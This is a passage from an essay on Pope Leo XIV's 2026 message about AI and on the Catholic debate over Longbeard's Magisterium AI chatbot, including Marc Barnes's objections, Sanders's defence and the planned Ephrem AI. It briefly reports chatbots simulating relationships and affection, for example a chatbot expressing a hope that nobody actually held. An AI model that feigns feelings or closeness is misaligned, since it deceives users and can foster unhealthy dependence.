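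On 17 May, World Communications Day, Leo spoke about the day from his window after the midday prayer. He encouraged everyone to promote communication that will "always respect the truth of the human person", according to Crux. The National Catholic Register reported that he also spoke about peace and the start of Laudato Si' Week, a yearly campaign on care for creation. The next day the Vatican announced the publication date of his encyclical, and attention moved to the encyclical.

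Chris Altieri, who wrote the Crux article, thinks AI has arrived just as agreement about what it means to be human has weakened. If he is right, calling the challenge "anthropological" identifies the subject of the dispute but won't settle it, because people who don't believe God made them in his image will start from a different idea of what a person is.

Hardly anyone seems to have criticized the message as too hostile to technology, too vague or too secular, perhaps partly because most of the commentary came from Catholic writers and broadcasters, whose work the World Day celebrates and whose profession Leo defends. The charge of vagueness would have been partly fair. Schmitt (2026), in *World Communications Day Message Outlines AI's Risks for Humans*, praised the message's "specific advice", and Leo is specific about checking sources and security settings, but much less specific about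 what the laws he wants should contain. A critic could also have pointed out that Leo hardly mentions God after the opening paragraphs.

### The argument over Catholic chatbots

Leo's message came out during an argument about a Catholic chatbot, Magisterium AI, though it never mentions chatbots made by Catholics. Magisterium AI answers questions about Church teaching and cites its sources. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported that the model's only sources were 27,000 Church documents and that its maker, Longbeard, claimed up to 100,000 monthly users in July 2025.

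Marc Barnes, the editor of the Catholic magazine *New Polity*, writes instead that Longbeard licenses a larger company's LLM and adapts it. He is probably right, since 27,000 documents are far too few to teach a model fluent conversation. If so, a Catholic chatbot can inherit a general one's habits, including its friendliness.

Just after Christmas 2025, in New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, Barnes asked Longbeard to shut the chatbot down. He had three main objections:

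1. Talking with something that cannot converse is an irrational act, even for users who know it is software. Barnes compares them to an Israelite who dances around the golden calf while insisting that he knows it's only a statue.
2. An LLM can give the right answer only *probably*. "A dice-roll is still a dice-roll," he writes, even if it comes up six every time.
3. Christians pass on their faith as witnesses to something they believe, and nobody stands behind a chatbot's words in this way.

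Barnes asked the chatbot what God wanted from his life. Its reply gave what he calls a correct-ish generality and expressed hope that he would find peace. He objects that nobody actually had that hope.

In a lecture at a London church on 5 December 2025, Longbeard's chief executive, Matthew Harvey Sanders, had called Magisterium AI "not an oracle" but a tool, in a passage Barnes quotes, and said that Longbeard tells users never to take an AI's word on faith alone (Sanders, 2025). His *In Defense of Catholic AI*, a reply to another critic, Lily Abadal, argues that abandoning such projects would surrender a mission field to "relativist technologies". Sanders and Barnes later debated in person. According to the host's summary, in Musings of Old Curmudgeon's *Can Catholics Talk to AI Chatbots?* (2026), Sanders holds that the chatbot should lead people to sources and not replace teachers or pastors.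 He also sees the Vatican as open to the creation of a true artificial intelligence, according to New Polity's *Debate*.

Both men can find support in the January message. Leo tells people to treat AI systems as tools and to check the sources they give, which is easier when a chatbot cites an encyclical by name. He also calls it deceptive to simulate a relationship, and a good wish that no person made is a small example of this. But he doesn't call conversation with software irrational in itself, and in the Italian text he criticizes chatbots made *excessively* affectionate. The golden calf argument goes well beyond anything in the message. Barnes and his colleague Reuben Slife went through the text line by line on a New Polity podcast, *Pope Leo XIV on AI Chatbots*.

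Barnes's second objection is the weakest, because a reader who opens the cited document no longer depends on chance. His third is stronger, at least for believers, and it suggests a compromise. Longbeard could offer a search tool that displays passages from popes, councils and saints, without greetings or good wishes, so that readers would see only the words of people who believed what they wrote. Barnes might accept that, since he writes that he considers chatbots evil but not LLMs.

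In June 2026 Sanders announced Longbeard's Ephrem AI, which is due in 2027 and will answer moral and spiritual questions and offer prayers, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). In his London lecture he had said that Ephrem would also compare a secular model's answers with Catholic texts and flag conflicts, which is close to the outside checking Leo recommends. Answering spiritual questions and offering prayers is riskier, because someone who brings a chatbot his moral doubts and prays with its help may come to treat it as a spiritual director, whatever its maker calls it.

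### Little response from the technology world

No leading AI company seems to have answered the January message publicly, and researchers and technology commentators paid it little attention. Leo had made it easy to ignore by naming no company, setting no deadline and alluding to AI companies' founders only through a magazine cover. Character.AI and Google had just settled with Garcia and had little to gain from discussing Leo's warning about affectionate chatbots.

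The closest thing to a reply came from Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and Inflection AI. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot it promoted as kind and supportive. In *Divine Intervention in AI*, Hoffman writes that Leo "is asking the right questions about AI". But he was responding to a later speech in Cameroon, where Leo warned that AI could hollow out human relationships, and to President Trump's attack on the pope as "weak".
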